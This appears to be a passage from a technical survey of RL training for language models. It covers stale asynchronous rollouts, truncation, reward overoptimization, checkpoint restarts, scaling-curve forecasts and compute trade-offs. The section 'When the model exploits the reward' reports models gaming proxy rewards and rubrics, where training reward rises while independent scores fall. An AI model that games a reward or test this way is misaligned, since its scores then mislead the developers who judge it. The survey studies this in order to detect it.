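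Studies disagree on whether replay helps with a single step per batch. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced replay of the generator's choices and reported better training, while Zheng and colleagues found no gain in that setting. They point out that the earlier paper's runs lasted at most 180 steps and had a smaller mismatch. Recorded choices also go out of date, and according to *PR2* (2026), replay is stable only while they stay close to the choices the current model would make.

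### Answers from an outdated policy

Answers vary greatly in length, so a run that waits for the slowest answer in each batch leaves many processors idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by letting the generator keep working while the training program updates the policy. The generator then uses old weights until the next synchronisation.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much delay plain GRPO tolerates. They trained language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, varying the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the update at which training collapsed.

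| Learning rate | Synchronised every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.0000005 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.0000002 | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 0.0000001 | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Runs collapsed when the learning rate multiplied by the synchronisation interval was too high. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate.

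Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000005 doubled that time but didn't prevent collapse. These runs often improved before they failed, so longer improvement doesn't show that a lower rate has solved the problem. With synchronisation every 32 updates, a run at 0.0000001 collapsed at update 320, while one at 0.00000008 stayed stable for about 1,400 updates.

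Most settings had a single seed, and the collapse times are only as precise as the synchronisation interval. The limits don't transfer directly to other models. An 8-billion-parameter model collapsed after twice as many updates at the same learning rates. Khatri and colleagues, whose algorithm truncates importance weights, found that letting the training program get four or eight updates ahead of the generator worked equally well. Their generator receives new weights after every update, even in the middle of an answer, which keeps the data fresher than waiting for a whole batch to finish.

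Song and colleagues also looked for an early warning in the cosine similarity between successive gradients. In runs near the stability limit, the similarity stayed as low as in stable ones and rose only around the time of the collapse, too late to be of much use.

Li and colleagues explain why stale data can be more dangerous than rounding errors. In their runs, the numerical mismatch of a low-precision generator stayed near 0.02 per token, measured as a difference in log-probability. The difference caused by old weights grew a hundredfold, because each biased update moved the policy further from the generator and so made the next update more biased. (Qi and colleagues did see the numerical mismatch grow before a collapse. Li and colleagues' runs lasted only 40 steps, which may have been too short for that.)

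The right correction therefore depends on the cause. Li and colleagues compared several corrections on an arithmetic puzzle, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The outdated generator kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. "Centring" subtracts the average gradient that the generator's own probabilities would produce at each point, which removes the unwanted pull described earlier.

| Correction | Test accuracy, low-precision generator | Test accuracy, outdated generator |
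|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with an up-to-date, full-precision generator. Centring alone fixed the rounding problem, but no correction made up for the generator's old weights. Without any correction, the model ended up worse than before training. The test had only 64 problems, so small differences between corrections mean little, but the gap between the two columns is large.

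Ordinary PPO clipping didn't help with the outdated generator because it measured change from the policy at the start of each batch, which left out earlier changes since the generator's last synchronisation. To limit those changes too, clipping has to measure change from the generator's weights.

Importance weights also stop working once a few tokens dominate them. The effective sample size measures this as a fraction of the batch:

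$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]}$$

where ρ is the importance ratio and its mean is 1. If 99% of tokens have a ratio of 0.9 and 1% have a ratio of 10.9, the mean is 1 but the effective sample size is only about one half. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it fell below one half at step 11, and from that step on the run drifted away from normal training. Li and colleagues therefore synchronise the generator whenever the effective sample size drops below one half. On this model, doing so prevented collapses that occurred with clipping and centring alone.

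### Answers that reach the length limit

Reinforcement learning often makes answers longer, and some eventually hit the length limit before giving a result. The truncation rate, which is the share of answers that the limit cuts off, is one of the easiest warning signs to log.

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments with 768 answers per batch, a truncation rate of 10 to 15% typically made training unstable, and performance didn't recover without intervention. Their initial setup failed this way after about 3,500 GPU-hours. ScaleRL, the recipe that combines their best settings, kept the rate below 5% for more than 90% of an 8-billion-parameter model's training. With a larger batch of 2,048 prompts, the rate sometimes approached 7%, but training remained stable.

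Truncation and instability occur together in these figures, but Khatri and colleagues did not vary truncation on its own. They point out that dropping truncated answers shrinks the batch. That effect alone seems too small to explain the instability, since losing 12% of 768 answers increases the random error by less than 7%. Truncation may do more harm by removing mostly long answers to hard problems, which biases the remaining batch towards easy problems. It could also be a symptom of a model whose answers have already become long and unfocused.

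ScaleRL limits length by interrupting the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with a sentence telling it to stop thinking and give its final answer. The main alternative is a length penalty. In the version that Khatri and colleagues tested, the penalty for a correct answer rises steadily from 0 at 12,000 tokens to 1 at 14,000, so a correct answer of 13,000 tokens loses 0.5. Replacing interruptions with this penalty brought no improvement. Raising the limit also helps. With room for about 34,000 tokens, truncation briefly reached 4% and then fell below 2%.

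Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues recorded a much more extreme case in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write lists of up to ten ideas for solving a mathematics problem. A larger model with fixed weights then made 128 attempts using those ideas. The researchers used two reward rules to score each list. "Max-of-max" gave 1 if any attempt succeeded, while "max-of-mean" gave the success rate of the best idea. If the best idea led to 6 correct answers in 13 attempts, the list earned 1 under max-of-max and 0.46 under max-of-mean.

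Max-of-mean learned faster at first, with a pass@128 of 0.386 at step 200 compared with 0.353. By about step 300 the two were level, and both then fluctuated around 0.38 to 0.40. Near step 750, pass@128 under max-of-mean fell to about 0.28 and later only partly recovered. Truncation had already reached about 60% near step 720. Around the same time, the model moved further from its starting point and its entropy rose sharply, the opposite of the entropy collapse described earlier. Labiad and colleagues attribute the fall to this instability, because truncated lists are of little use to the larger model.

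The reward rule may not have caused the collapse. The max-of-max run stayed stable but ended at step 750, just when the other run failed, so it might have collapsed too if it had continued. Running both rules past step 900 with several seeds would help settle this.

### When the model exploits the reward

A run can also get worse while its reward keeps rising, because the reward only approximates what the designers want. The classic measurements come from Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained models against a learned reward, the proxy, and judged them by a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human preferences. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula as

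$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

*R* is the gain in gold score, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches 1.36 when *d* is 2.7 (a KL divergence of 7.4) and falls back to zero when *d* is 7.4 (a KL divergence of about 55). In the 2024 paper, the same formula also fit methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

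In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. Stopping training at the right divergence would have worked as well as the penalty.

The same pattern appears with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. In a medical run described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the proxy had climbed to 72% and the gap between the two had widened from 29 to 44 points, which puts the gold score at about 28%. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The gold scores came from different tests than the training tasks, so harder questions may account for part of the gap, but they can't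 explain the fall in the gold score because the test stayed the same.

Rubric dropout makes the rubric harder to exploit by removing randomly selected criteria at every step. As *RubricArmor* (2026) explains, the model then never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* repairs flaws in the rubric before training starts, so the two methods can be used together.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) keeps the rubric score as the reward but uses an independent evaluator to decide how much to trust it. The rubric score fell from 0.5640 to 0.5492 while results on outside evaluations improved, so a drop in training reward doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

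A reward can be imperfect without causing a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks answers correctly, and GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the error has no effect. The harm comes from errors that favour particular behaviour. In one case from the paper, a prompt change raised the measured quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, without making the model any more precise at finding defects.

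Automatic checks of mathematics or code leave less room for reward exploits but don't rule them out, since reward rose while accuracy fell in Verma's run. In such cases, Verma first looks at each component of the reward separately and audits what the model is doing. If one component accounts for most of the recent rise, the best place to look for the exploit is in answers that score highly on that component.

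### Returning to a checkpoint and testing one change

Once evaluated performance has clearly fallen, it makes sense to stop the run, because further training usually makes the damage harder to undo. The logs can then help in choosing which cause to test first.

| Sign | Likely cause | First change to test |
|---|---|---|
| The two programs disagree even with identical weights, and the gap grows | Numerical mismatch | FP16 in both programs |
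| They agree after each synchronisation, then drift apart | Outdated answers | More frequent synchronisation |
| Truncation passes about 10% | Answers outgrow the limit | Interruptions or a higher limit |
| Training reward rises while an independent score falls | Exploited reward | A corrected reward |

To distinguish the mismatch from the effect of outdated answers, the training program has to score the answers again using the generator's old weights. Any disagreement with the generator that remains is numerical, and the rest of the original disagreement comes from changes in the policy. Several signs may appear together, as they did before the step-750 collapse, and the earliest is the best candidate for the cause.

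The restart should use a checkpoint from before the warning sign appeared, not just from before the score fell. In Labiad and colleagues' run, a checkpoint from step 720 would have looked acceptable on pass@128 but already had a truncation rate of 60%. As in the restart test for oversized steps, one copy runs unchanged for comparison and the other gets only one change. Changing precision and synchronisation together might rescue the run, but it wouldn't show which change mattered.

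Both copies have to run well past the point of the original collapse. This matters most when the change is a lower learning rate, which may only delay the failure. Suppose a run collapsed at update 320 and restarts from update 200 at half the learning rate. If the pattern Song and colleagues found holds, a setup that is still unstable would now collapse after about 240 more updates instead of 120, so running for 150 without a collapse would not show that the change had fixed the problem.

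Such comparisons can take a lot of compute. Zheng and colleagues estimate 5 to 6 GPU-hours per gradient step for their 30-billion-parameter model, so two copies of 300 steps each would take 3,000 to 3,600 GPU-hours. It is worth first checking whether the run was still improving before its performance fell. Labiad and colleagues' max-of-mean run had made nearly all its gains by step 200. The next 700 steps, at about 413 seconds each, took some 80 hours and brought no lasting improvement, so the step-200 checkpoint was already the one to keep.

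## Estimating whether more compute will pay

A curve fitted to a run's evaluations can estimate both how much the last doubling of compute gained and how quickly the gains are shrinking. Recent progress alone shows only the first. Fitted curves can also help compare setups before any full-length runs. Their reliability depends on how much of the curve the run has already covered.

### A curve with a ceiling

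Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate *R* after *C* GPU-hours of training as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate before training and *A* is the asymptote. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve has the shape of an S. When *C* is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, it simplifies to

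$$R(C) \approx A - (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^B,$$

so every further doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to *A* by about $2^B$. With *B* = 1.5, each doubling leaves about 35% of the distance.

Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 mathematics problems from the training set and had the model answer each one 16 times every 100 steps. They discarded evaluations from roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, because the score rose quickly at first and didn't yet follow the curve. They tried every *A* from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 values of $C_{\text{mid}}$, fit *B* for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

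A curve with three adjustable constants will fit almost any steadily rising series, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve can predict later scores. A better test is to fit the curve to scores from the first half of the compute budget, extrapolate it to the second half, and then run the second half to see whether the scores match the extrapolation.

The estimated plateau also depends on the form of the curve. Researchers usually describe pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, with a power law. Here that is $A - D/C^B$, where *D* is a constant. On an 8-billion-parameter model's longest run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave an asymptote of 1.0, and one fitted between 5,000 and 50,000 gave 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 over both ranges, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

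### A worked forecast

The three setups below are invented. Each starts at $R_0$ = 0.20 and has *B* = 1.5. The slow starter has the higher asymptote but takes longer to get halfway there.

| GPU-hours | *A* = 0.60, $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,000 | *A* = 0.65, $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,000 | Slow starter: *A* = 0.65, $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.388 |
| 8,000 | 0.556 | 0.600 | 0.501 |
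| 16,000 | 0.583 | 0.631 | 0.583 |
| 32,000 | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.624 |

In the first setup, doubling the compute from 16,000 to 32,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate by only 0.011. Khatri and colleagues allow a margin of ±0.02 on *A*, based on three runs with identical settings, so the gain is smaller than the uncertainty about the pass rate the run is approaching.

If the same 16,000 GPU-hours went into a new run of the second setup, it would reach 0.631, more than the first setup could reach with unlimited compute. The slow starter is a harder choice. A new run of it would only draw level with the old one after 16,000 GPU-hours, and would need 32,000 to reach 0.624. Switching to it makes sense only if the budget is large enough. (Continuing from the old checkpoint under the new settings might be cheaper, but these curves describe runs from the start.)

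A short pilot run would be misleading here, because at 4,000 GPU-hours the slow starter is 0.108 behind and anyone comparing scores would drop it. The million-environment Kinetix run would have looked just as bad on a small budget. At 16,000 GPU-hours the two scores are equal, but the slow starter gains 0.041 from the next doubling and the first setup only 0.011, so recent gains are more informative than scores.

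### The 100,000-hour run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare settings and combine the best ones into the ScaleRL recipe. Their longest run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed the forecast closely. A larger mixture-of-experts model also followed its forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

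These forecasts were easier to get right than they appear. According to the published coefficients (*B* = 1.70 and a halfway point of 10,909 GPU-hours), the longest run had already risen 93% of the way from $R_0$ to *A* when the fit ended, and 98% by the end of the run. Its second 50,000 GPU-hours can't have added more than about 0.03 to the pass rate, so even a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. The larger model had risen about 90% of the way when its fit ended. The forecasts therefore show that the curve can predict roughly the last tenth of a run's gain, and that ScaleRL can train for a very long time without collapsing.

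The fitted curve can only rise, so it can't predict a decline. When Khatri and colleagues tested recipes from other laboratories, a GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more answers reached the length limit. A fit to its earlier scores would not have predicted this, so a forecast doesn't replace monitoring for the causes of degradation.

### Which settings raised the asymptote

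Some settings changed the fitted asymptote, while others mainly changed how fast the run approached it.

| Change | Asymptote | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer at higher numerical precision | 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| CISPO or GSPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher | CISPO kept improving almost linearly for longer |
| Batch size from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 to 0.645 | Halfway point from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours |
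| Room for about 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 0.610 to 0.645 | Halfway point from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours |
| Sending new weights to the generator after every update | Similar | Much faster |
| Different ways of normalising advantages | Similar | Similar |

The precision change works by reducing the numerical mismatch between generation and training. CISPO uses truncated importance weights instead of clipping, and GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer. With DAPO's loss, raising the upper clipping limit raised the asymptote up to a point and then lowered it. CISPO gave about the same results with its weights capped at 4, 5 or 8.

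Larger batches and longer answers behave like the slow starter in the worked forecast. Smaller batches looked better early on, but the larger ones overtook them. Entropy fell almost identically, step for step, in the runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, so the larger batch must have helped in some way other than preserving entropy, plausibly by reducing update noise.

The figures for precision and loss type come from short runs. Khatri and colleagues compared most settings in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some became unstable beyond that. Discarding the first 1,500 GPU-hours leaves fewer than 20 evaluations per run for fitting the curve.

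They also ran leave-one-out tests, in which they started from the full ScaleRL recipe, changed one setting back and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The effects were much smaller in these longer tests. Nearly all the variants had asymptotes within the ±0.02 margin, including those with lower precision or DAPO's loss. The remaining differences were mostly in speed. With DAPO's loss, for example, *B* was 1.77, compared with 2.01 for the full recipe. To compare speeds, they set *A* to the same average value for all the runs before refitting *B*, because a fit can often trade a higher asymptote for a slower approach.

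The two sets of results are compatible, because ScaleRL's other settings probably prevent much of the harm that low precision did to the simpler starting setup. Higher precision still helped the mixture-of-experts model trained with ScaleRL. The gain from 0.52 to 0.61 is therefore a reason to try higher precision on a stalled GRPO run, but a run that already uses a strong recipe may not gain as much.

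### When the asymptote is a guess

The middle of the S-shaped curve is almost straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. In the first invented setup, the pass rate is 0.304 at 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.400 at 2,000 and 0.496 at 4,000, a steady gain of 0.096 per doubling. A straight line through these points predicts 0.687 at 16,000 GPU-hours, but the true curve reaches only 0.583. The data up to 4,000 GPU-hours fit both almost equally well, because the curve hasn't begun to bend.

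In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a log-linear one, which gains a fixed amount per doubling of compute, to their two runs with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Up to step 200, both curves fitted very well and were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, bringing total compute to almost twice the amount used for fitting. The run trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear forecast more closely. The run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted, and the log-linear forecast was too high by a growing margin.

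So the same model, trained with the same algorithm on largely the same problems, followed a different curve in each run. A good fit at step 200 did not reliably show which curve a run would follow. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that both curves are close approximations over a short enough range, in a simplified model of how training changes a model's choice of strategy. A sensible forecast from such a range would include both curves and treat the gap between them as uncertainty.

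The fitted asymptotes can be very unstable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the run with code data scored 36.7% at step 200. Its fitted asymptote was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. Both fits used the same scores, but by the first fit the run had nearly 12 more points to gain, and by the second about one. For the mathematics-only run, the GPU-hour fit put the asymptote at 100% and the halfway point at more than a million GPU-hours, which only means that the data contained no information about a ceiling.

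Forecasts were also less reliable outside mathematics. Mathematics scores mostly followed the fitted curves, but programming and planning scores often strayed from them, and scores on single tests were noisier than the average. Predicting these scores is harder than what Khatri and colleagues attempted, because their validation problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A forecast of the validation score can be right even if the abilities users care about have stopped improving.

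### Forecasts that assume no ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fit a different curve to the error rate *L*, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong:

$$\log L = -k\log C + E.$$

The constant *k* is the learning efficiency and *E* sets the starting level. Doubling the compute multiplies the error by $2^{-k}$. For example, if *k* = 0.1 and the error is 50%, one doubling lowers the error to 46.7% and ten doublings lower it to 25%.

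Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, repeating each configuration three times. The formula fitted the results with an *R*² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. It also predicted the later part of a run from its early steps, and the 72-billion-parameter model's efficiency from the smaller models' results. Llama 3 models followed the same kind of curve.

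This evidence helps plan a run that is still improving, but it can't identify a premature plateau. The formula has no asymptote below a perfect score, so it predicts that enough compute will eventually remove every error. Tan and colleagues link the constant efficiency to the phase of rapid improvement. A run that falls below its forecast for several evaluations in a row has probably left that phase, in which case the forecast for the remaining compute is too optimistic.

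### More answers per problem or more updates

A fixed amount of compute can pay for many small updates or a few large ones. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on H200 processors, with three base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They count compute in sampled answers:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per update, *n* the number of answers per problem and *M* the number of updates. Suppose a run can afford 1,048,576 answers and uses 32 problems per update. With 8 answers per problem it makes 4,096 updates, and with 512 it makes only 64.

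The best number of answers per problem, *n*, rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Runs with few answers per problem improved quickly but plateaued early, while runs with many started slowly and kept improving for longer. On problems that the model initially solved 30 to 60% of the time, 512 answers per problem was best at the largest budgets, and even 2,048 did no better. On problems it initially solved at most about 6% of the time, the best *n* levelled off sooner, and 512 gave worse final results than smaller values. This is probably because large groups use a lot of compute on problems that still yield no correct answer, and the model would improve more from extra updates on the solvable ones.

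On the easier problems, the extra answers mainly increased the share that the model got right in all four attempts, while on the harder ones they mainly increased the share that it solved at least once in four.

These results cover values between the 16 and 512 answers per problem that *BroRL* compared. They also bear on whether *BroRL*'s gain came only from larger batches. In one experiment, *IsoCompute Playbook* fixed the total at 8,192 answers per update and varied how many problems shared them. On the easier set, giving more answers to fewer problems worked better as runs got longer. Lower noise is unlikely to explain this, since using fewer problems makes the gradient noisier, if anything. On the harder set, the pattern was irregular.

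The proposed explanation is interference between problems. They all share one network, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Some of the easier problems ended training with a success rate near zero, although the model had started at 30% or more on all of them. With the same compute, larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect when they varied the number of answers per problem at a fixed batch size, but they tried only 8 to 32 answers per problem, in batches of 768 answers. They expected clearer differences with larger batches, and the results at a batch size of 8,192 support this.

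If a run with 8 answers per problem has levelled off, extrapolating its curve can predict the gain from more updates with 8 answers, but not the gain from using the same compute with 64.

### When the training problems run out

The size of the training set also limits how much extra compute helps. When *IsoCompute Playbook* cut the easier set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of answers per problem fell from 512 to 256. Runs that used 512 overfitted and got worse on the validation problems.

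Moderate repetition seems harmless, though. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant and varied how often each problem appeared. Repeating a smaller set of problems as many as 25 times did not significantly reduce accuracy compared with using more distinct problems, but 100 repetitions caused clear overfitting. They measured only the average pass rate. In the 20-epoch run described earlier, pass@256 fell while pass@1 stayed nearly flat, so a number of repetitions that is safe for pass@1 may be too many for pass@256.

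### Starting from a better model

The compute could also go toward a stronger starting model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because they could control every stage of training. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model got a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

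Most of these runs ended before their curves began to level off, so Shen and colleagues fitted a log-linear curve to each run rather than estimating an asymptote. They then compared the level and slope of each curve with the model's pretraining. Models with a lower pretraining loss, which predicted human moves better, scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. This relationship strengthened during reinforcement learning, with the rank correlation rising in magnitude from 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope and the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data.

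The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total budget. For the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, it was better to keep pretraining, because reinforcement learning was wasted on a weak starting model. For pass@16, extra pretraining was often the better use of compute even at larger budgets, since reinforcement learning barely changed the larger models' scores.

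The general pattern also appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Checkpoints pretrained on more tokens, from 10 to 200 billion, scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster. But this test covered only one model size, and the exact shares from chess may not apply to other tasks.

A larger model can help in the same way. In the ScaleRL study, the mixture-of-experts model had a fitted asymptote of 0.71 and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. However, Tan and colleagues found that learning efficiency rose more slowly with model size beyond 32 billion parameters. For the same compute, their 32-billion-parameter model at first outperformed the 72-billion one because it could make more updates.

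### What laboratories report

Companies have greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. More recent reports describe steady returns. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta unveiled its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it described the gains from its reinforcement-learning pipeline as "smooth, predictable". Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the training of MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps".

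Both reports suggest that long runs needn't stall after a few hundred steps, but they are weaker evidence about how much a further extension would gain. According to Cheng and colleagues, the log-linear gains for Muse Spark were in training scores, which can keep rising after held-out performance has levelled off. Microsoft AI does show results on outside tests of mathematics and programming. But the middle of an S-shaped curve also looks log-linear, so a log-linear climb over the observed range could still level off later. Companies also have more reason to publish successful runs than stalled ones.

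Even if the score keeps rising by the same amount with each doubling of compute, further gains get expensive, because each doubling costs as much as the whole run so far. Whether another doubling is worthwhile depends on how much the extra points are worth and on what another setup could gain for the same money.

Another industrial study, Liu, Lu and colleagues' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), did find saturation when training models to judge whether posts and accounts broke Meta's rules. Performance rose smoothly with more training data, more answers per prompt and more steps, then gradually levelled off. With a reward based only on the final verdict, it reached a ceiling quickly. The model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, because a bare verdict earned as much as a reasoned one. They therefore added rewards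 for the quality of the reasoning, which made the models more consistent and more faithful to their instructions. A curve fitted to the original run would have estimated the ceiling for that reward only, and adding compute would not have shown what a better reward could achieve.
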